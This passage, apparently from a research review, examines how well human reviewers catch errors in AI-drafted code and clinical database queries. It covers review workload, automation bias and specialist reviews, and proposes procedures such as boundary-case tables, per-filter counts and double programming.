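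Reviewers also have less time for each change if AI multiplies the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year.

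The company roughly reached its goal in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. By then each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the added ones were larger. Reviewers would have had to double their reviewing hours to spend as long on each one as before. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment, and automated tools came to review more pull requests than people did.

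Panko (2006) cites several studies of real programs in which faster inspection found fewer errors. He also says that catch rates fall sharply when people inspect long pieces of code at once.

He and colleagues found no sign of damage in the company's figures. Developers reversed accepted changes at the same rate as before, and later fixes also stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the number of changes doubles and the same share are faulty, the number of faulty changes also doubles.

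Reversals are also a poor measure of silent errors, since someone has to notice a fault before reversing it. By this measure, the edit that silenced the blood lead alert in Boston would have counted as a success for 850 days. A company that builds data pipelines could likewise see a steady reversal rate while its cohorts slowly became less accurate.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with no limits on how much AI its engineers could use. The study can't separate the effect of a heavier workload from that of reviewing AI-written code, because both increased at the same time.

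### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. Spinellis applies its two standard forms to code review. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong that the system proposed, such as `age > 18`. In an error of omission, she fails to notice something the system left out. If the model's draft doesn't require a recent eGFR result, a clinician who would have included that test in her own query may not notice that it is missing.

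In Singh and colleagues' code review experiment, participants who accepted wrong revisions made errors of commission. But the AI label made no supported difference, so the cause may be a general readiness to accept any finished suggestion. A reviewer with this habit is just as likely to let an error through as one who trusts AI in particular, but warnings to distrust AI probably won't correct this habit.

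A more direct test would ask half of a group of clinicians to write down the conditions they expect before they open the model's query, and have the other half start from the query. If the second group overlooked more missing conditions, starting from the draft would be the likely reason. The label experiments don't make this comparison, because everyone in them starts from finished code.

People who search for something that seldom appears, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, tend to miss a larger share of cases than people who see it often. They get used to finding nothing and stop searching sooner. If the same is true of code review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer.

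None of the experiments on reviewers described above varied how often errors occurred, and they used far more errors than a good model would make. Panko's students had eight on a single page, and most of the code at Microsoft had at least two bugs, whereas a hospital reviewer might read 20 correct queries before reaching a faulty one. Yu and colleagues' reviewers may have seen errors this rarely, but their rising approval rates could equally come from habit or from better code. An experiment could measure the effect of error frequency by giving the same faulty queries to two groups of reviewers, one of which sees a fault in every second query and the other in every twentieth.

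Better models would still make the output safer overall. In the earlier example, 80 of 200 defective changes got past a reviewer with a 60% catch rate. If a better model made only 50 defective changes, but her catch rate fell to 30% because she so rarely saw an error, 35 would get through. A hospital that still assumed a 60% catch rate would expect only 20.

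## What do domain specialists catch and miss?

A clinician is often the last person to check a hospital query, but no published study appears to have measured how many known errors clinicians or scientists catch when they review AI-drafted pipeline code.

Evidence is missing on how well people catch wrong AI-drafted queries, even when they know SQL. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), SQL users who had a model's help wrote less accurate queries than those who worked by hand. They spent less of their effort writing queries and more checking the output, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the checking helped. The paper proposes testing this by planting wrong queries and comparing how many of them users catch with each tool.

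The closest test of subject knowledge is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), in which researchers showed marketing and sales professionals a model's analyses of marketing data, with plain-language explanations of the code. They repeatedly told participants that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to find any. Participants still frequently missed flaws that could lead to bad decisions, even though many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to recognise. Splitting each answer into steps and listing alternatives for each decision helped, but participants often struggled to reason through them. If clinicians are similar, explaining the SQL in English won't be enough for them to catch flaws reliably.

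### Twenty-two analysts

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people who analyse data at a large software company. Most were managers or engineers, and 13 could write simple programs at best. Participants checked how Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code, had answered questions about everyday subjects such as flights, hotels and groceries. In eight of the ten main tasks, the answer contained errors that the tool had made on its own. In the other two, it was correct. Participants could see an explanation, the code, and tables of the data before, during and after processing. They practised on a faulty answer first, so they knew what might go wrong.

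Each person checked one to four answers, for a total of 52 checks. In 41 of these, they began by working out what the model had done. When they noticed something odd, they usually turned to the data to see whether it made sense.

Gu and colleagues don't give a catch rate, but they list the steps of every check, so it is possible to count how often someone noticed a possible problem:

| Error in the analysis | Checks | Possible problem noticed |
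|---|---|---|
| The model misread the data, alone or with another error | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| The model miscalculated or misread the question | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| None | 13 | 6 (46%) |

These percentages may overstate how often analysts caught the actual error, because an analyst may have noticed the wrong problem. Analysts also had suspicions about almost half of the correct answers, although they may have dismissed those suspicions later. They were barely more suspicious of miscalculations than of correct work. The percentages are rough because the counts are small and the same people appear in several rows.

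The errors in the first row tended to show up in the tables. In the hotel data, for example, the model treated a column named "2021" as each hotel's rank in that year, but the column was only a marker. Five of six analysts noticed a problem. The model had also written down its assumption about this column, and Gu and colleagues observed that people often found errors faster when it did.

A miscalculation could produce a plausible number. When asked how many items bought in November were returned, the model counted units instead of distinct products, and two of four analysts missed the error. One of them had gone through the original data by hand, but accepted the answer because it matched an expectation based on the model's own explanation and code. A clinician could make the same mistake with the kidney query if she reads the SQL first and then checks the listed patients against it.

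In one task, the model had to list the five top-rated Nivea products, but its filter was too restrictive and missed the brand "Nivea Men". All four analysts noticed a problem, and at least two identified the missing brand. One became suspicious because more than five products in the original table had a rating of 5, while the model's list included lower-rated products.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The analysts could open the full table and sort it, and most people know that cosmetics brands sell products for men. The pharmacist with the nightly kidney list has no such table to check it against.

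### What shows in the result

Specialists can catch some errors because the results conflict with what they know. One of the 22 analysts saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot", and the model had counted bookings instead of flights. Similar suspicion could expose the Bayer queries that counted billing records instead of hospital stays.

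Reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) raised 51 concerns about three AI systems that analyse biomedical data. For two of the systems, these included 12 logic errors (such as contradictory conclusions), 11 statistical errors and 6 conflicts with established biology. One reviewer objected that a system had run 159 statistical tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the effects were real, about eight tests would pass by chance on average (159 × 0.05). A reader can spot this from a written report without opening the code. The reviewers' catch rate is unknown because nobody counted the errors they missed.

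Other errors leave the result looking normal. MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes, contains both kinds. GPT-4 extracted facts from the notes, and Python scripts used them to calculate the scores in the answer key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found many naturally occurring errors in this key.

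In one case, GPT-4 extracted an impossible value for albumin, a blood protein, perhaps by confusing it with haemoglobin. A doctor who saw the value would probably notice the error at once. In another case, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15, counted one item twice. A patient who should have scored 9 might get 12, which is just as believable. A doctor would have to read the script or recalculate the score to find the mistake.

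Several errors from earlier sections can be sorted in the same way:

| Error | What a specialist might notice without reading the code |
|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | an implausible rate |
| Reversed effect of starting vision on keeping good vision | a result that contradicts clinical experience |
| Impossible albumin value | the value, if the pipeline displays it |
| Coma scale item counted twice | nothing, unless the total exceeds 15 |
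| Keyword search in place of diagnosis codes | nothing, unless the cohort is far too large |
| `age > 18` for `age >= 18` | nothing, unless she looks for 18-year-olds |

The albumin row shows that what a pipeline displays affects which errors its reviewer can catch. If it displays only the final score, the impossible value is as hidden as the double counting. A specialist can also dismiss a correct suspicion because surprising results are sometimes real. In the eye-disease study, the model's summary presented the reversed effect as a paradox, which gives a busy reader an excuse to accept it.

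An error can also be too small to notice, like the loss of 184 eyes in Wu and colleagues' study. Shen and colleagues mention that GPT-5-mini sometimes used quartiles instead of percentiles, which is also easy to miss. If someone asks for the 90th percentile of a blood test and the code returns the upper quartile, the value will be too low but will usually look reasonable.

### Physicians who worked out the answer themselves

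MedCalc-Bench had passed peer review and was widely used before Ye and colleagues audited it. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, five times on each of the 1,047 answers in the test set. It flagged 279 answers (27%) as probably wrong in at least four of the five runs.

A physician then picked seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the model on all seven. This only weakly supports the audit, because he had read the model's criticism before deciding. With seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval for his agreement rate runs from 65% to 100%. He also saw only flagged cases, so his review can't show how many errors the model missed.

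In a second check, the model recalculated the scores from the notes without seeing the original answers. Three physicians then calculated the scores themselves from the notes for 50 cases where the two sets of answers differed most, in most cases without seeing either answer. Their result matched the original answer in 10 cases and the model's new answer in 37.

The physicians found many wrong answers without reading the scripts. But they had to read each patient's notes and calculate the score from scratch, which nobody could do every night for a whole hospital. Only one physician worked on each case, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians also make mistakes and disagree. The 50 cases were also the most contentious ones, so the figures don't describe the whole benchmark.

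The comparison was also too coarse to catch some faulty selection conditions. For whole-number scores below 20, it counted two answers as matching if they were within one point of each other. CURB-65, a pneumonia score, gives one point for being 65 or older. A script that used `age > 65` would score every 65-year-old one point too low, and the comparison with the physician's score would still record a match.

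### Clinicians who corrected a list in both directions

Denaxas, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes*, had clinicians review lists of medical codes, which form part of many selection conditions. The researchers wanted to extract 31 common measurements, such as blood glucose and weight, from family doctors' records for some of UK Biobank's roughly 500,000 volunteers. To do this, they needed to know which codes doctors used for each measurement. A rule-based algorithm, with no language model, found 1,651 candidate terms, kept 423 and rejected 1,228.

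The clinicians reviewed both the terms that the algorithm had kept and those it had rejected. They removed 103 of the kept terms (24%) and restored 44 of the rejected ones (4%), for a final list of 364. Wrong inclusions were therefore about seven times as common among the kept terms as wrong exclusions were among the rejected ones. The misplaced patients in the chart-review example showed a similar imbalance. If the clinicians had seen only the kept terms, they would have had to think of the missing 44, or 12% of the final list, themselves.

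The most serious omissions were for glucose, where the algorithm found only 60% of the terms the clinicians wanted. It rejected terms whose code didn't begin with the same three characters as the most common one, but the coding system stores "Plasma glucose level" and "Plasma glucose" in different branches. For red blood cells, it wrongly kept terms for nucleated red blood cells, which are a separate measurement.

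Some corrections depended on knowing how doctors keep records. For example, the clinicians added "eosinopenia" to the terms for counting eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Eosinopenia is the diagnosis of a low count, but a doctor may record the count itself under that term. A programmer who didn't know this could study the code at length and not notice that the term was missing.

The clinicians' decisions defined which terms were errors, so the fact that they caught all 147 errors is not evidence that they missed none. If they overlooked a useful term among the 1,228 rejected ones, the study counted it as correctly rejected. They also could not restore a term that never became a candidate. Denaxas and colleagues say that this could happen with terms that exist in only one of the two coding systems, though they think it unlikely. They also say that they had no independent standard for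 comparison.

A list of codes is also easier to review than a query. A clinician can judge "Plasma glucose" without looking at the other terms, but the effect of `latest_egfr < 60` depends on the brackets, the time window and how the database fills the column.

### Five doctors with an answer key

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Clinical Research?* (Wang, Danek and colleagues, 2024), five doctors with varying programming skills used models to write analysis code for tasks drawn from published clinical studies. The median share of the doctors' submitted code that came from the models was between 84% and 88% on easy tasks and reached 96% on the hard tasks of one study.

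The doctors submitted their code only after it had passed all the test cases, which compared its output with answers the researchers already knew, such as the number of patients in a dataset. A doctor whose code dropped some patients would therefore learn of the problem from a failed test. The share of code they reused doesn't show whether doctors can correct AI drafts without such tests, because they may have noticed many errors by themselves or none.

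The same study shows why doctors without such tests would have a harder job. Most of the models' wrong code ran but gave an incorrect answer. When Wang and colleagues let the models revise their code using the test results and error messages, the models fixed many of the crashes, which anyone would notice, and wrong answers made up a larger share of the remaining failures. These models were from 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors, but the errors left after automatic repair will still tend to be wrong answers rather than crashes.

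### One curator and 436 rules

*A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes a larger review by a single person. Models from four companies read the documentation of 68 public collections of physiological recordings and proposed rules for a bedside monitor. For example, a rule might detect a period of stillness after a burst of movement, since such stillness can follow a seizure. Removing duplicates and merging similar rules left 436.

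One curator made all 2,180 judgements, assessing each rule on five points, including whether the literature supported it, whether its threshold was sensible and whether the monitor had the right sensor. The company classed 94 rules as ready to build and set the rest aside for further testing, clinical review or other uses. The problems it found included invented citations and thresholds that no longer matched their sources.

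An AI system later checked 50 of the retained rules and concluded that about half needed a feasibility test first or clearer conditions for use. The curator may have missed fewer problems than this suggests, because the AI system could have been wrong, and it may partly have repeated doubts the curator already had, since most of the 436 rules weren't classed as ready. The AI system's objections mainly concerned what the monitor could measure, not clinical logic. Paukstys works for the company and withholds the rules, so nobody outside the company can settle the disagreements. A blind review of the same 50 rules by a second person would have given a better idea of what the curator missed.

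### Whether specialists open the code

Specialists can only catch errors in code they open. Scientific peer review would be a good place to study how often they do, because many researchers now submit code with their papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Researchers had submitted source code with 74% of the papers, with a median of 18 code files per paper, and one paper had 8,285.

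Kim and colleagues cite earlier work to say that human reviewers often skip code inspection when they are short of time, but they did not measure this themselves. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 written criticisms from human and AI reviewers for correctness, importance and supporting evidence.

Reading the code can reveal problems in specific lines. In one published example, an AI reviewer of a paper on simulating molecules quoted the line that solved the central equation and pointed out that it had no safeguard for nearly identical inputs. The two human criticisms shown for the same paper are questions about alternative methods. These are only illustrations, so they can't establish how often human reviewers opened the code files.

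The human reviewers also tended to raise different points. For a typical human review, another human reviewer of the same paper raised only about 26% of its points. This suggests that one specialist's review will leave out much of what another would mention, but 26% isn't a catch rate for errors, because many criticisms are matters of judgement.

Whether reviewers open the code could matter more than how skilled they are at reading it. If half of a hospital's reviewers open the SQL, and those who do catch 60% of the errors visible only in the SQL, the overall catch rate for such errors is 30%. Better SQL training would not help the reviewers who don't open the code.

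### Does subject knowledge make up for weak programming?

Defenders of expert review sometimes argue that a clinician needn't read code well because she will recognise a wrong answer, and the evidence supports this for some errors. Denaxas's clinicians corrected lists that a programmer might have accepted, and an analyst needn't read Python to see that *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film.

The results from the 22 analysts also give some reason to think that programming skill matters less than one might expect. The nine who said they were very comfortable with code noticed a possible problem in 14 of their 18 checks of faulty analyses (78%). The others did so in 14 of 21 (67%), and chance could easily explain the gap. Some who didn't know Python translated the steps into SQL or a spreadsheet language. Others felt less confident in their conclusions because they understood the code poorly.

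But these analysts had experience with data, a third kind of knowledge, and weren't specialists in flights or hotels. They knew to ask whether a table had one row per booking or one per flight, and whether a total was plausible. Gu and colleagues conclude that this experience is often indispensable, while knowledge of a particular programming language isn't. A clinician may know medicine very well and have little experience with data.

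The marketing professionals in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* are a better test of the claim because they worked in the field that the data came from. They were given explanations instead of code and still missed serious flaws. Their weak programming can't be the whole reason, since many of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. People who know a subject evidently don't always apply that knowledge when they review a finished analysis. The certified accountants in the earlier spreadsheet experiment also did only slightly better than other people.

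Knowing how to program doesn't guarantee a reliable review either. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, all the participants knew SQL, but their positive remarks about an answer didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, whether they or a model had written the query. A hospital therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence, whatever her background.

Almost no evidence supports the claim that domain specialists catch errors that leave the result plausible. A nephrologist may know more than anyone in the hospital about reduced kidney function, but this won't tell her that a patient query has dropped an 18-year-old whose name she has never seen. She could still find the error by asking to see the youngest patient on the list or a few patients the query rejected, which would give her something to judge with her medical knowledge.

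Researchers could directly test whether subject knowledge makes up for weak programming by giving the same AI-drafted queries to clinicians who can program, clinicians who can't, and programmers without medical training. Half of the planted errors would produce an implausible result, and half would show only in the code. Each half would include conditions that are too restrictive and conditions that are too broad. If subject knowledge does make up for weak programming, the clinicians who can't program should catch about as many errors in each half as the clinicians who can.

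## Which review procedures find errors that reading the code misses?

Most of the procedures in this section turn a condition in the code into a patient, a count or a second result that a reviewer can judge. For example, a nephrologist who doesn't know that a query omitted an 18-year-old patient can still object if someone describes him to her and says that the query left him out. Few studies have measured how many errors these procedures find, and even fewer have used code written by a language model.

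### Comparing the code with the plan

The simplest procedure is to read the code against the specification in both directions. The reviewer first takes each phrase of the specification and finds the code that carries it out, which exposes omissions such as a forgotten eGFR test. She then takes each condition in the code and finds the phrase that justifies it, which exposes additions such as `AND ward = 'renal'`. Someone who only reads the code from top to bottom can easily miss an omission, because nothing in the code indicates that something is missing.

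Wu and colleagues made a checklist from the errors in their eye-disease study. Before accepting a result, the reviewer inspects the formulas, the eligibility rules and the number of rows in the data. She compares the code with the plan, even if the plan is excellent, and checks that the written summary describes the same run as the script. A clinician also checks that the direction of each effect makes biological sense.

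Some of Wu and colleagues' advice applies before the model writes anything. The plan should say whether each limit includes the boundary value, for example by using "18 or over" instead of "adults". It should avoid words like "may" and "consider", which make a requirement sound optional. They also recommend giving the reason for each exclusion, but this didn't keep the injection count out of the formula in their study. Their recommendation to check the formula line by line is safer.

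The paper didn't test whether reviewers catch more errors with the checklist. It also warns that checking the code line by line uses up much of the time the model saved, a problem it calls the "verification time-tax".

Similar comparisons of human work have found many departures from the plan. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* covered 89 randomised trials with an available plan. In 54 of them (61%), the analysis differed from the plan without explanation, and 28 (31%) had an unexplained difference in which patients the analysis included. These differences aren't necessarily errors, but a reviewer would want to know about each one.

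### A table of boundary cases

In this procedure, the clinician invents a few patients and decides whether the kidney query should select each one. A programmer enters them in a small test database, runs the query and compares the results with the clinician's decisions. The clinician should decide before seeing the code, because someone who has just read `age > 18` may accept it as the rule.

For software whose failure could cause a crash, the aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, a method for choosing test cases. In its basic form, the tester needs two cases for each condition in a decision that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes, which proves that the condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with n conditions usually needs only n + 1 cases, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

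The longer version of the kidney query has six conditions, so seven cases can do the work of 64:

```sql
WHERE age >= 18
  AND (on_drug_x = TRUE OR on_drug_y = TRUE)
  AND latest_egfr < 60
  AND egfr_date >= CURRENT_DATE - 365
  AND NOT (on_dialysis = TRUE)
```

The first seven rows of this table meet the aviation requirement, and the other four test limits and an empty field:

| Row | Age | Drug | Latest eGFR | Days since eGFR | Dialysis | Select? | Faults exposed |
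|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | X | 45 | 30 | no | yes | AND for OR between the drugs |
| 2 | 40 | Y | 45 | 30 | no | yes | AND for OR; drug Y missing |
| 3 | 40 | neither | 45 | 30 | no | no | drug test missing |
| 4 | 17 | X | 45 | 30 | no | no | age test missing |
| 5 | 40 | X | 60 | 30 | no | no | `<= 60` for `< 60`; eGFR test or brackets missing |
| 6 | 40 | X | 45 | 366 | no | no | date test or brackets missing |
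| 7 | 40 | X | 45 | 30 | yes | no | dialysis test or brackets missing |
| 8 | 18 | X | 45 | 30 | no | yes | `age > 18` for `age >= 18` |
| 9 | 40 | X | 59 | 30 | no | yes | limit too low, such as `< 50` |
| 10 | 40 | X | 45 | 365 | no | yes | `>` for `>=` in the date test |
| 11 | 40 | X | 45 | 30 | empty | clinician decides | empty field treated wrongly |

Only row 8 exposes the error in `age > 18`, which should be `age >= 18`. The faulty query gives the right answer for the first seven rows because their ages, 40 and 17, produce the same result under both conditions. A team can therefore meet the aviation requirement and still miss this error if it doesn't test the boundary value, 18.

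Rows 1 and 2 show that AND was written instead of OR. The faulty query selects only people who take both drugs, and nobody in the table does, so it returns no one. If every invented patient had taken both drugs, the table would not have revealed this fault.

Row 11 has no right answer until the clinician decides what an empty dialysis field means. The query as written drops this patient.

Writing the table probably takes less than an hour, and a computer can rerun it after every code change. In Basili and Selby's experiment, participants who tested values at the limits found more faults of this type than those who read the code, which gives some reason to expect the table to help.

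In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both 2026 models, to draft code for rules that follow clinical guidelines. The researchers revised the code after checking its structure, testing it on example cases based on the guidelines and reading it themselves. They don't report how many errors each check found, and they state that the checks aren't independent clinical validation.

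A boundary table also depends on its inputs and expected answers. If the programmer types 45 straight into the column `latest_egfr`, the test can't reveal that the real column holds the result from admission. To expose that error, the programmer has to run the whole pipeline on a test patient with two blood results, perhaps 80 at admission and 45 yesterday. If the clinician wrongly believes that 60 is the right limit for drug X, her expected answers will contain the same mistake.

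### Counting the records lost at each filter

The programmer can also run the query one filter at a time and report how many patients remain after each. Here are invented counts for a hospital with 20,000 current patients. The correct query keeps patients whose dialysis field is empty, assuming an empty field means "no" at this hospital.

| Filter | Correct query | `age > 18` | AND for OR | Empty dialysis fields on one ward dropped |
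|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17,000 | 16,820 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| On drug X or Y | 900 | 897 | 12 | 900 |
| eGFR below 60 | 300 | 299 | 4 | 300 |
| eGFR from the past year | 270 | 269 | 4 | 270 |
| Not on dialysis | 250 | 249 | 4 | 215 |

A pharmacist who supplies these drugs to hundreds of patients would probably question the figure of 12. The dialysis fault is harder to see in the final count, because 215 is as believable as 250. But a kidney nurse who knows that only about 20 dialysis patients take these drugs would notice that the last filter removed 55 patients. The counts are almost useless for finding the strict inequality, since nobody knows offhand whether a hospital has 17,000 adult patients or 16,820.

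Counts are easy to produce, and a specialist can compare them with what she knows about the hospital. They are less useful if nobody has a reliable estimate of what they should be.

In *Medical Data Pecking*, Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025) tried to get expected figures from a language model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, looked up statistics about a disease and wrote tests that compared them with a dataset. The researchers ran 67 of these tests on data from people with chronic kidney disease in All of Us, an American research programme, and 65 failed. Forty of the failed tests used correct reference figures. Many tests may have failed because the programme deliberately recruits more people from underrepresented groups. A reviewer who received 65 warnings would struggle to pick out one caused by faulty code.

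Across four groups of patients, only 43% to 61% of the tests had accurate reference figures. For proportions, the tests accepted anything within 15% of the expected value. The dialysis fault would therefore pass, since 215 is only 14% below 250.

### Reading the charts at the edges

Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used an implausible result to decide which charts to read. They had searched a New York hospital's records for 1996 to 1999 and selected 18,715 cases of pneumonia caught outside hospital. People had written the selection rules, and the errors occurred naturally. The researchers sorted the cases into five classes of severity and compared the death rates with those from an earlier study in which researchers reviewed records individually. The overall pattern was similar, but the healthiest class had almost twice the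 death rate of the next healthiest.

Manual review showed that the rules had included people with other conditions, such as cardiac arrest, cystic fibrosis or a transplant. It also found patients in the wrong class. When someone arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, staff had little time to record symptoms, so the patient looked healthy in the data apart from having died.

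The researchers then required a formal diagnosis of pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. This cut the cohort to 1,935 cases, and the death rates no longer differed significantly from the earlier study's. But the correction probably made an overly broad condition too strict. Very short admissions didn't require a discharge summary, so the new rule also removed patients who died soon after arrival. This may be why the death rate in the most severe class was now somewhat below the earlier study's.

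Most of the original cases were classified correctly, so a small random sample might have looked fine. Hripcsak and colleagues found it most useful to review the mildest cases, the most severe cases, and those with the greatest effect on the result, in this study the deaths. They don't report how many charts they read or how many errors this approach missed.

A reviewer can choose excluded charts in a similar way. In the 10,000-record example, reading 50 random charts from the patients left out had only about a 42% chance of exposing the over-restrictive rule. She can improve the odds by reading only the charts of patients who would be on the list but for one filter. In the invented hospital, the dialysis filter removed 55 such patients, 35 of whom aren't on dialysis. If she reads five of the 55 charts at random, she has an over 99% chance of finding at least one wrongly excluded patient.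 For the age filter, this group is the children and 18-year-olds who pass every other test, and there may be few enough to read all their charts.

The programmer has to produce this group by running the query with and without the filter and taking the difference. If he searches for `on_dialysis = TRUE` instead, he will get only the 20 real dialysis patients, because SQL again leaves out the other 35, whose field is empty.

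### Two reviewers for every code list

A boundary table won't reveal that a list of diagnosis codes is incomplete unless one of the invented patients has a code that the list lacks. The DaRe2THINK trial handled its code lists separately. It tests whether earlier use of blood thinners prevents strokes and cognitive decline in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The trial finds candidates by searching the records of more than 13 million patients in England, so a faulty list could affect who gets invited and which outcomes the researchers see.

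Wang, Mobley and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic approach to outcome assessment from coded electronic healthcare records*, describe four steps:

1. A team of clinicians and data scientists turned each criterion into something the records could express. Family doctors' records have no entry for "major bleeding", for example, so the team combined codes for bleeding with codes for a hospital stay.
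2. They searched the code dictionaries with terms agreed with clinicians, followed the hierarchy to related codes, and added codes from published lists.
3. Two people independently marked each code for inclusion, exclusion or further review. A senior investigator adjudicated disagreements, and senior clinical experts then reviewed every list.
4. The team compared the number of patients each list found with published estimates and with figures from the scheme that pays family doctors for good care.

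The search covered 1,176,611 codes and led to 77 lists. For heart failure as an outcome in family doctors' records, the reviewers considered 430 codes and kept 100. Because they saw both the rejected codes and the kept ones, they could correct wrong exclusions as well as wrong inclusions, as Denaxas's clinicians did.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two reviewers disagreed or how many codes the senior experts changed, so we can't tell how much the second reviewer added. The two sets of marks would also let us use capture-recapture to estimate how many relevant codes both reviewers missed, although the estimate couldn't include codes that the search never found. The team plans to compare the coded outcomes with detailed hospital records for some participants, which could reveal events that the lists miss.

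### Writing the program twice

In double programming, two people independently write the same analysis from one specification and compare the outputs. If one writes `age > 18` and the other writes `age >= 18`, their lists in the invented hospital differ by one patient, so they look for the reason even if neither had suspected the age test.

Independent programming is standard in clinical trials. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2017 survey answered by 31 British trials units. Of the units, 24 (77%) used independent programming and 10 used code review. Most of those that used independent programming did so mainly for the trial's primary outcome.

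There seems to be no published figure for how often double programming finds a discrepancy. In 2019, Zheng wrote in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results* that there was no research on the reliability of double programming. The nearest evidence comes from 37 reanalyses of published trials, 35% of which implied a different conclusion from the original, according to HealthDay's *Reanalyses of RCTs Can Lead to Different Conclusions* (2014). But many deliberately used other statistical methods or outcome definitions, so the 35% isn't an error rate.

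Researchers could plant errors and measure what share of them a review procedure catches. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, built ten synthetic packages of cancer trial results and planted 15 discrepancies in each, but to test their own checking software. They point out that checks across tables still depend heavily on a reviewer's inspection, which can miss logical or arithmetic discrepancies. Two programmers who each reproduce one table may not notice, for instance, that the tables give different numbers of patients.

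Zheng uses a mathematical model to study the errors that double programming can't find. The model divides a program into small steps, and an error stays hidden if both programmers make it in the same step. Suppose the program has 500 steps and each programmer independently gets 2% of them wrong, or ten steps on average:

hidden errors = 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2

visible differences = 500 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6

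Programmers who work from the same document don't make all their errors independently. If they did, double programming would find nearly every error. But if half of each programmer's ten errors come from misleading phrases in the specification that affect both of them in the same way, about five errors stay hidden and only about ten differences appear. That is fewer differences than with independent errors, but 25 times as many hidden errors. Zheng assumes independence and concludes that more discrepancies probably mean more hidden errors, which may be wrong when the programmers share a misunderstanding.

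A specification might ask for patients with an "active prescription". If both programmers take this to mean any prescription that nobody has cancelled, their lists will match, but both will include patients who finished the drug months ago. Zheng recommends that the second programmer study the trial's protocol, analysis plan and data forms independently.

Finnemeyer and Phares's *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* reports another threat to independence, this one in the drug industry. The second programmer usually sees the first one's results and sometimes the code. At worst, she adjusts her program until it reproduces the original numbers, including the errors.

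A language model can write the second program at almost no cost, but independence is doubtful if the same model also wrote the first. In Wu and colleagues' study, seven of the nine runs from a high-level aim selected 5,794 eyes, and two selected the correct 5,978. There are 36 ways to pick two of these runs:

| Result of comparing two runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both have the wrong cohort size, and they agree | 21 (58%) |
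| The runs disagree | 14 (39%) |
| Both have the right cohort size | 1 (3%) |

When two runs agreed, they were almost always wrong. This result comes from one model on one task, so the percentages won't apply elsewhere, but it shows that agreement between runs can be poor evidence that they are correct.

Having a second company's model check the first model's work may help. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about trials in newborns with brain injury. ChatGPT handles the question, and Claude independently validates the result. The system allows at most one repair and gives no answer if the problem remains. Models from different companies can still misread a specification in the same way, particularly if it is unclear.

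Double programming takes about twice as much programming time. Finnemeyer and Phares recommend reserving the fullest checks for outputs where an error is both likely and serious. Their examples include the dataset with one record per patient, because every safety and efficacy result depends on it.

### Sending clinicians the least certain cases

Sometimes a rule can't settle every case, and a clinician has to read some of the records, ideally the ones most likely to be wrong.

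Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, developed a way to choose them for cancer treatment histories. Researchers often select patients by line of therapy, meaning whether a patient is on her first course of treatment, her second, and so on. Records seldom state the line directly. If a patient stops two drugs and later restarts them, she may be resuming the same line after a break or starting a new one because the cancer has returned.

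The researchers, who work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, used GPT-5-mini to decide at each change of treatment whether a new line of therapy had begun. They compared its decisions with clinicians' earlier decisions for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model disagreed with the clinicians on 56 of 780 changes, and these natural errors were concentrated in a few kinds of case. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but 5% of the errors. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 9% of the changes and 34% of the errors.

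Their method groups similar changes and learns from the clinicians' corrections. It first estimates how often clinicians count a change of this kind as a new line:

r = (changes counted as a new line + 1) / (changes reviewed + 2)

If the model says that a new line has begun, the starting estimate of its chance of being wrong is 1 − r. If it says that the old line continues, the estimate is r. The method then updates this figure with the number of times clinicians have overturned the same decision:

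chance of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (decisions reviewed + 4)

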